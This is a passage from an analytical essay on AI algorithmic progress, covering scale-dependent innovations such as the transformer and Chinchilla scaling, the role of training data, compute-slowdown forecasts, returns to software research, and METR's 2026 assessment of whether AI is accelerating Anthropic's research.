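| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of the adjustments changes over a run | under 1.05 times |

Together, these changes save less compute than the product of their separate savings. Four of them came after the original transformer of 2017, and multiplying their separate effects predicts a saving of 3.55 times. But a model with all four older parts needed only 1.33 times as much compute as one with the newer parts. The group compares this to a Model T engine, which would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. An estimate that multiplies the gains reported for individual methods will therefore be too high, especially since papers that introduce a method tend to report larger gains than later comparisons.

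Replacing the LSTM with the modern transformer saved more, and the saving depended on the size of the run. It was 7.9 times at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29 times at about 3 × 10¹⁶. (The paper's first version gave 6.3 and 26.)

### Two lines with different slopes

If we subtract the floor from the loss and use logarithmic axes, the scaling law from the first section becomes a straight line. Some improvements shift the line sideways and save the same fraction of compute at every size. Others make the line steeper, so the saving grows with the size of the run. These are the scale-dependent innovations. The lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted are

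LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Setting the two losses equal shows that the compute an LSTM needs to match a given transformer grows as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The measured advantage rises from 7.9 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 29 times at 3 × 10¹⁶, and extrapolating to 10²² gives a few thousand times. The curve for the transformer with the older parts is almost parallel to the modern one, with a slope of 0.089 compared with 0.093.

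The other large change whose benefit depends on scale was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 a DeepMind group showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this correction from published scaling laws instead of running an experiment. By their formula, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 at 10²² and 7 at 10²³.

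Extrapolating their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the frontier in 2023, they find that all the changes together reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 relative to an LSTM. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that reduction on a logarithmic scale. The other changes combined give less than a threefold reduction, most of it from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The estimate for these models, a factor of two, comes from other people's studies.

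Suppose developers had discovered nothing after the modern transformer with mixture-of-experts and had only made it larger each year. Its efficiency would still have grown by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, according to the paper's first version, but would have stayed at exactly twice that of an ordinary transformer. The yearly rates in the previous section therefore include an unknown amount of progress that required more chips but no new ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this dependence on scale as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress wouldn't work without also limiting compute.

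### How far the lines can be trusted

The experiments show convincingly that the transformer's advantage grew with scale in small runs, but frontier models in 2023 used about 10,000 times as much compute as the largest of those runs. The first version of the paper extrapolated further, to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and estimated a total saving of 21,400 times. That estimate has not been checked directly, because nobody has trained a competitive LSTM near that scale.

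A small error in either slope produces a very large error over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% either way. When they held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value, the saving in 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. When they changed the slope but not the other constant in the formula, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. The first range is more sensible, because the second method also changes the predicted losses within the range they measured. Still, the paper's revision alone roughly halved the estimate for 2023, from 6,930 to 3,360.

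The slopes could be wrong in either direction. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so better settings might make the LSTM's line steeper. For example, turning off one standard LSTM setting cut a small model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But the LSTM's measured line could also be too steep, because the group trained on passages of only 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and LSTMs do worst when they must remember something from much earlier in a text.

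The paper also doesn't test the effect of better data, because every model in its scaling experiments was trained on the same collection of web text. The 88% is a share of only the changes the group examined, which together fall about sixfold short of the 22,000 they set out to explain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data could fill part of that gap.

### The case for data

Beren Millidge thinks data accounts for much of the progress. By his account, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025 have practically identical architectures and training setups, yet Qwen3 is far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, all close to what benchmarks test. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would do better on questions about obscure forum posts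 from 2008, but nobody tests for that.

Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data, each had around $1 billion in revenue when he wrote in 2025, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell. The comparison of the two models is suggestive, but Qwen3's dataset was also larger, so some of the improvement came from more training. For a cleaner test, Millidge proposed training an old and a new design on both old and new data with the same compute.

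Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small experiment to compare the two. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages. Since loss isn't comparable across datasets, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

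At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. Their compute figures don't fit that description well, since independent savings should multiply to about 44 times, but the newest recipe and data together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Much of the gain from one therefore overlapped with the gain from the other, and the exact split depends on which improvement we count first.

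The result may also not hold for frontier models. Careful data selection helps a small model a lot because its capacity is limited, while a large model can learn from almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large model would have to be trained on it many times over. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which one carefully filtered dataset reportedly cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, but most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. Patel and Han add that many model improvements do little for efficiency in small runs and mainly prevent large runs from breaking down. Their experiment couldn't detect that benefit.

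The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText because the benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in plain English. It might have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test. Even so, the comparison is the best direct evidence that some of what is called "algorithmic progress" comes from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* had already suggested that better data might account for most software progress.

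Patel and Han didn't study synthetic or expert-written data, where much of the recent effort has gone. Distillation from a larger model is the oldest common example. In 2019 Hugging Face used it to make DistilBERT, which was 40% smaller than Google's BERT and kept about 97% of its performance on a standard language test. The small model got better without a better architecture, but only because Google had already trained the large one. Distillation can therefore make existing abilities much cheaper without improving the most capable models.

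Whether data can keep improving is disputed. Filtering draws on a finite stock of web text, and *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a LessWrong post that shared Millidge's argument, predicts slower progress once the data runs out between 2028 and 2031. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's reply that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, so this source of progress might speed up. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) likewise concludes that data shortages would slow a rapid acceleration but not stop it.

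### Which innovations mattered

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, combined these pieces into a rough account of progress since 2018. Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, relies on Gundlach and colleagues for many of his numbers. He thinks the transformer, with well-chosen settings, was a very important idea, and that later improvements to the core learning algorithm probably add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. His estimate combines factors of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2 for changes they left out.

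He puts other improvements in four separate groups. The first made it practical for models to handle long documents, which he considers very important but can't quantify. The second makes better use of particular chips. This can save a lot of money compared with a careless first attempt, but the savings stop once a chip is fully used. The third is better data. The fourth includes RLHF, reasoning and tool use, which give models new abilities and can't be measured as efficiency gains.

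To check whether this was plausible, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's scores for about $73 of computing. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He attributes the 600-fold fall in cost to cheaper hardware (6x), better learning algorithms (5x), better use of the chips (2.5x) and better data (8x). He chose these figures to show that his account could fit the total, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

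Byrnes disagrees with Epoch AI's older finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. He thinks most of that trend comes from counting the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM as new progress every year.

Byrnes also disputes a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei that algorithmic progress was running at about four times a year, which would compound to about 16,000 times over seven years. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%. Amodei might count the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who had already counted the extra chips at 60% would be counting that gain twice.

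Amodei may have meant that progress had only recently become that fast, as some of Byrnes's commenters suggested. Amodei also knows about methods that Anthropic hasn't published, while Byrnes's total covers public ones. The previous section gave evidence that Anthropic's recent models used less compute than outsiders thought. Byrnes's tenfold estimate is reasonable for published changes to the core algorithm, but it could be much too low for what the leading companies have done privately since about 2024.

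### What happens if compute growth slows

If most software gains need scale, slower growth in compute also means slower software progress. Ege Erdil's position, described earlier, depends on such a link between compute and software progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a link of this kind in a different way and uses it to forecast METR's time horizon.

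They assume that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, with A for software efficiency and C for training compute:

Y = F(A × C)

They also assume that software efficiency improves through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ describes how much faster progress becomes with more experiments, and β describes how much harder each further gain is. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay constant, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so

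growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Software therefore improves steadily only while experimental compute keeps growing. Since 2019, both the time horizon and compute had grown at roughly constant exponential rates. This implies that a given percentage increase in effective compute always adds the same percentage to the horizon, which we can call γ per 1%. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total research compute, then

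growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. If the horizon had been doubling every 7 months, it would then double every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, over about four orders of magnitude, but flattened somewhat at the top. The slope was similar in both families. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and said that two families aren't decisive.

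The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, as The Information reported them in 2025. In those plans, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The table gives some of the results for OpenAI's models.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
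| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the two model families is real, the delays are longer, and models reach 50% success on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

The most important assumption is that experiments are the only input to software progress. The equation leaves out researchers, so AI that does research can't speed up that progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. When they added human researchers and assumed that staff numbers keep growing while compute growth halves, the horizon's growth fell by about 45% instead of 50%. But they didn't model a jump in the number of effective researchers caused by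 AI joining the work.

Progress since then has been faster than even the no-slowdown forecast. A month of work is about four times as long as a week, or two doublings, so the old trend implied that AI would manage one-week tasks in late 2027 or 2028. METR's tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra could do them in 2026, although METR had by then changed its set of tasks. This would fit the model if compute had grown correspondingly faster, but METR found that it hadn't at Anthropic. Horizon growth therefore doesn't seem to be strictly proportional to compute growth. The projected delays could still be roughly right for a slowdown after 2028, when experiments might limit progress even if research labour is plentiful.

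### Whether researchers would find other methods

Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill, accept that past progress has favoured large training runs. They compare two simple formulas for capability, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The usual one is A × T, where better algorithms always help. The extreme alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

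In the alternative model, better algorithms help only until compute limits them. Suppose algorithms (A) and compute (T) are both 100, so capability is 10,000. If researchers raise A to 1,000 and T stays the same, the usual formula gives 100,000, but the alternative still gives 10,000. An AI that discovered much better algorithms would then have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

But the historical pattern has another explanation. Compute was growing quickly, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that would work well in next year's larger runs, and little reason to improve runs of a size their employers were about to abandon. They also couldn't have tested methods that needed far more compute than they had. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that get more from a fixed amount of compute, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call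 this directed technical change, meaning that the kind of innovation people produce depends on what is scarce.

The Chinchilla correction fits this explanation. As Byrnes points out, the original mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and researchers found it fairly soon after that. The transformer fits less well, because its inventors built it for machine translation in 2017, when training runs were small, and not for the scale it later reached.

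There is also some evidence about what people find when the target stays small. The nanoGPT speedrun, described earlier, shows that a fixed target can produce large gains, but many of them came from better use of particular chips, and such gains are limited. In Patel and Han's experiment, six years of public recipes reduced the compute needed at small scale by only a factor of 3.7. But this is a weak test of the reply, because the people who wrote those recipes weren't trying to get the most out of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

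### What this means for an advance made today

If today's advance comes from a new algorithm that works equally well at every scale, developers keep the whole gain even when compute stops growing. Such an advance brings transformative AI closer in the way the second section describes, and a surprising number of them would be good evidence that research is going faster than forecasters thought.

A forecaster who already knew how fast compute was growing should have expected an advance that comes from running an old method at larger scale, so it gives them little reason to change their timeline. Such an advance is also not evidence that progress would continue without more chips. But a new idea whose benefit grows with scale could matter more than it first appears to. On the fitted lines, the transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of about eight in a small run and of thousands at the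 frontier, so small early tests of a similar discovery would greatly understate how much sooner later milestones would arrive.

The effect of better data on later progress depends on where the data came from. Developers keep the gains from filtering web data more carefully, but they can't repeat them many times. Examples written by experts improve the skills they cover and may do little for others. If a stronger model can write useful training data for its successor, the advance causes further progress for as long as the data keeps improving.

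A larger version of Patel and Han's experiment could separate these cases. Researchers would train models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using several amounts of compute from 10¹⁹ to at least 10²² FLOP, and test them on programming and reasoning as well as easy questions. If the advantage of new data shrank as the runs grew while the advantage of new recipes increased, scale would be the better explanation for progress at the frontier. If both advantages stayed the same, the small experiments would already have given roughly the right answer.

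The grid should include a well-tuned LSTM. The fitted lines predict that an LSTM trained with 10²¹ FLOP would only match a transformer trained with about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one two-hundredth as much. A 10²¹ FLOP run would use a thousand times the compute of the existing runs but still a tiny fraction of a frontier model's, so a university group could test the prediction.

Testing Cunningham and colleagues' reply would require giving researchers different goals. Two equally good teams could work for a year with the same total compute for experiments. One would look for the best method for a 10²⁰ FLOP training run, and the other for methods that improve most as runs grow. If the first team found large gains at 10²⁰ FLOP that the second had missed, slower compute growth would reduce software progress less than the historical record suggests.

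## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Christiano's discount on early gains shrinks if AI does the research, because research effort then rises with capability as well as over time. If this effect is strong enough, progress could keep accelerating even without more chips or staff.

### When the feedback sustains itself

How strong the effect must be depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists of AI measure this with r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If S is software efficiency and E is all the research done so far, then

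S ∝ E^r

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort per year rises in proportion to S:

dE/dt ∝ S ∝ E^r

Each doubling of E takes twice as much work as the previous one, but the AI researchers do that work 2^r times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

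| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 21 months | 10.1 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

Progress speeds up on its own when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1, unless someone adds more resources. At r = 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after about four years. That can't happen, so r must fall at some point, but it could stay above 1 long enough to matter a great deal.

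AI does only part of the research today. If a 1% gain in software efficiency raises research effort by φ% instead of 1%, the condition becomes φ × r > 1. With an r of 1.2, φ would have to exceed 0.83. If φ were only 0.5, r would have to exceed 2.

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same condition in a more general form. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the speed at which it improves and C is AI capability, acceleration sustains itself when

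ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on the speed of new ones, with research effort unchanged. The second is the feedback from AI, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the first term is well below 1, so companies need more and more researchers to keep progress steady. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of software and AI that also put it below 1. Any self-sustaining acceleration would therefore have to come from the second term.

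### Estimates of r

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates whether r is above 1 by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort grows. It uses the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort.

For language models, Eth and Davidson started from an estimate that training efficiency doubles every 8 months, which left out improvements made after pretraining. A second estimate, that the cost of running a model of fixed ability halves every 3.6 months, included the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of about six months for software efficiency. At that pace, r is above 1 if cumulative research effort takes longer than six months to double. It would be 2 if effort doubled once a year, and about 0.7 if it doubled every four months. They concluded that software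 probably improves faster than effort grows, which would put r above 1.

This method may give too high a figure. The 8-month estimate comes from the body of work that Gundlach and colleagues re-examined, and they traced much of the gain to methods that help more in larger training runs. Those gains would stop if the stock of chips stayed fixed. If r were estimated at 1.2 but a sixth of the measured software progress had depended on larger runs, the true value would be 1.0.

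The method also attributes all of the progress to human researchers, although they had more chips for experiments each year. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and have grown at the same rate, researchers were responsible for only half of the progress, and an apparent r of 1.2 falls to 0.6 when the supply of chips is fixed. If compute grew faster than the workforce, the correction is larger.

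### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a small test model, the same chips can train twice as many. Experimental capacity then rises with software efficiency even without new chips, and the correction from 1.2 to 0.6 mostly disappears.

This works for experiments that can stay at a fixed level of capability, but not for those that need nearly as much compute as a frontier model, because a more efficient algorithm doesn't make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP any smaller. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much easier to see in larger runs, so at least some important discoveries may require experiments near frontier scale.

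The dispute also turns on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. One common assumption is that research output is the square root of labour times experimental compute. Another is that the two are harder to substitute, for example

output = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute)

with both inputs starting at 1. The two formulas agree about the present but give very different results when AI multiplies labour and the chips stay the same.

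| Increase in research labour | Output if labour replaces compute fairly well | Output if it replaces compute poorly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |

In the last column, no amount of AI labour can more than double the pace of research. Cunningham and colleagues list such a limit among the ways the feedback could break down, along with shortages of data and of human skills that AI lacks, such as research taste.

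Training time is a separate obstacle, because a company that needs months to train each model can't improve it every week, however good its ideas are. Eth and Davidson think companies could use some efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of making models better. Each new model would then be somewhat less capable than it could have been, so training time would still slow an acceleration somewhat, even if it didn't prevent one.

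Real companies can also use revenue from AI to buy more chips, so their stock isn't fixed. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This feedback loop is slower than the software one because it requires building data centres.

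### How METR studied Anthropic

Before 2026, most of this argument was about a future in which AI did the research. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far about whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

According to Bot Mutiny, the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to METR's summary, reproduced on the blog thezvi, the data it saw included training compute, algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, headcount, spending on AI agents, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of those models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October.

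METR's main figures have very different foundations.

| Estimate | What it describes | How METR reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025, compared with before | Trends fitted to scores, including those of unreleased models |
| 1.4 times | The same comparison with models from all developers | The same method on wider data |
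| About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Staff judgement, using the scores and other internal evidence |
| Perhaps 80% | The part of the current acceleration due to AI | Staff judgement, which METR calls substantially uncertain |

If AI caused 80% of an acceleration from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7, the figure the AI Futures Project used when it revised its forecasts.

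Only the first two rows are statistical estimates, and even they depend on the index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that AECI covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

Readers have to trust METR's finding that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, Anthropic removed material including the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms, the estimates of acceleration in training, forecasts for future models and the analysis of several bottlenecks. METR's public finding also covers only training compute, so it doesn't establish whether Anthropic began adding chips for experiments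 more quickly, which could have sped up research without any help from AI.

In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. Evidence about what drove the speed-up would be the most useful for settling the causal claim, but it is also what Anthropic most wants to keep from competitors.

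There is some reason to trust METR's judgement on the redacted material, since researchers are less likely to talk themselves into a result they didn't expect. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of compute growth appear earlier, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Anthropic's own estimates

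Anthropic gave lower figures than METR throughout the summer. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvement.

A private version of the report was less clear-cut. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration factor in that version was just below two; the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall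 understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The estimates then rose. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR estimated 1.9 times and, Infobae reports, said its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within METR's margin of error, so these estimates don't show that the pace rose from one month to the next.

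The factor of two matters partly because Anthropic made it a threshold in its safety policy. The policy refers to "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) summarises the test in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thought the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered an earlier date and found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

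These positions are closer than they sound, because a true figure of 1.9 would be consistent with both "about two" and "not yet two". On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks and state where it stood in relation to its policy.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

A new training method could also have doubled Anthropic's pace. After METR's report, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI had already been through a similar change. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's public index began to rise about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025. Nobody had credited OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's doubling shouldn't also be the effect of large-scale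 reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

METR partly agrees, as it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is about 2026. Cotra argues that a faster pace is hard to sustain because it uses up easy ideas sooner, so research effort must have kept growing, and human hiring can't explain that growth. But OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 also lasted, apparently without much help from AI. Benchmark scores alone can't yet separate the two explanations, because under either one the line gets steeper from late 2025 onwards. Later scores would differ, because the line should keep getting steeper if AI is helping more and more, but not if the cause was a single change of method.

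The 1.4 figure for all developers is what nostalgebraist's account would predict, because OpenAI's models were already improving quickly before October 2025. It isn't strong evidence against METR, which asked about only one company.

A second alternative is that a single large model distorted the trend. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have used more compute than the trend predicts, since leaked information placed Mythos in a new tier of models larger than Opus. By Anthropic's calculation, Mythos Preview was 5.8 AECI points above the old trend line, but the smaller Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about 1 point above it. If size explains the jump, later models could return to a slower pace.

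dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to test this idea. A jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one also fits the scores well. dprkay agrees with METR that a jump alone doesn't fit. The difference matters for forecasts because only a steeper line keeps saving time. On this reading AI could still be speeding up research, but by less than the headline figure implies.

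Hiring may also have contributed, according to Xataka. None of these alternatives rules out an effect from AI, and METR saw data on compute, staff and algorithms that its critics didn't. But METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% is a judgement about how to divide one company's progress among several causes that changed at about the same time.

### Faster workers and faster progress

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

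METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey in an earlier risk report. When staff claimed a fourfold gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned exactly what they had been asked and how long they had spent answering. It called for senior researchers such as Jared Kaplan to give their own estimates of a precisely defined quantity.

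Records of code are less subjective but no easier to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures quantity and not quality. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) nevertheless argued that it implies researchers were more than twice as productive, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. For example, if research output were the square root of the product of code and all other work, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work would raise output 2.8-fold. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. His assumption is also doubtful, because AI can easily produce long code.

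Cotra works in the opposite direction, calculating in three steps how much faster researchers must have become for overall progress to double.

1. Training compute didn't grow faster, so software has to supply the whole acceleration. If software's share of ordinary progress is s, it must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as before. For a share between 50% and 67%, that is 2.5 to 3 times.
2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software. Cotra allows for some uncertainty in METR's figures and uses a range of 2 to 3, which gives 4 to 9 times.
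3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour must keep growing just to hold the new pace. She guesses that it is now about 10 times.

She notes that this agrees surprisingly well with the staff's 12. But the agreement depends on the second step. If labour accounted for two-thirds of research instead of half, a 2.5-fold gain in software would need only a fourfold gain in labour, not a sixfold one. If labour replaces compute as poorly as in the second formula above, no gain in labour would be enough to produce that software gain. In that case, either METR's figure is too high or Anthropic gave its researchers more compute.

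In the November edition of *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at public prices, up 62% in a month. OpenAI also asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months and, in a separate question, how much of its headcount. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount.

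The second answer gives a rough estimate of the gain in labour. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as good as a full team without agents, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people without them. Giving up 30% of compute implies a gain of about 1.4 times, if compute and labour matter equally. By Cotra's method, a 1.7-fold gain in labour makes software progress about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress less than 1.2 times as fast.

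That is far below the figures from Anthropic. OpenAI's agents may be less useful, or its researchers may have been reluctant to trade away so many colleagues in a survey. But people may also be more careful when they have to say what they would give up than when they estimate their own productivity. If so, the 12-fold figure is probably much too high, and most of the case for a doubling at Anthropic rests on benchmark trends and evidence the public can't see.

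### Why a doubling need not become a runaway

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, the pace may not keep rising. In September, before METR reported, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback is. They found that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual effect at around 9%, based on engineers' reports of their own gains. They concluded that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

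METR's findings don't contradict this. Anthropic's scores rose by about 29 points in a year on its own version of the index. Spread over those 29 points, even Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain in labour is only about 8% per point, and the staff's estimate of a twelvefold gain is about 9%, both below the 15% threshold. The recent return could be higher than the yearly average. Staff reported a doubling from 6 to 12 within a few months. If that took four months, the return was about 7% per point, and it would reach 15% only if the doubling took about two months.

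Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. Suppose it has about 60% of the strength needed, which is roughly 9 divided by 15. In a simple version of the model,

software growth = growth without feedback + 0.6 × software growth

so software ends up improving 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise. That is the low end of what Cotra's first step requires for overall progress to double. The pace then levels off, provided that people and chips keep increasing as before. With 80% of the necessary strength, software would improve five times as fast, and with 90%, ten times. Only at 100% does the limit disappear.

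Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect compounding by default, and that a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that this extrapolation fails, because each round of improvement adds less than the last. But those figures are rough, and small changes in them can reverse the result near the threshold where gains stop shrinking. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the following twelve months, including in data or compute for experiments, but it wasn't confident because its view had changed several times as it learned more.

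Feedback can also be strong in AI research and weak elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms against a clear target, from the broad capabilities that most of the economy needs. If AI gets much better only at narrow tasks, it could speed up its own development for years with much less effect on when transformative AI arrives. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, which are closer to the narrow kind.

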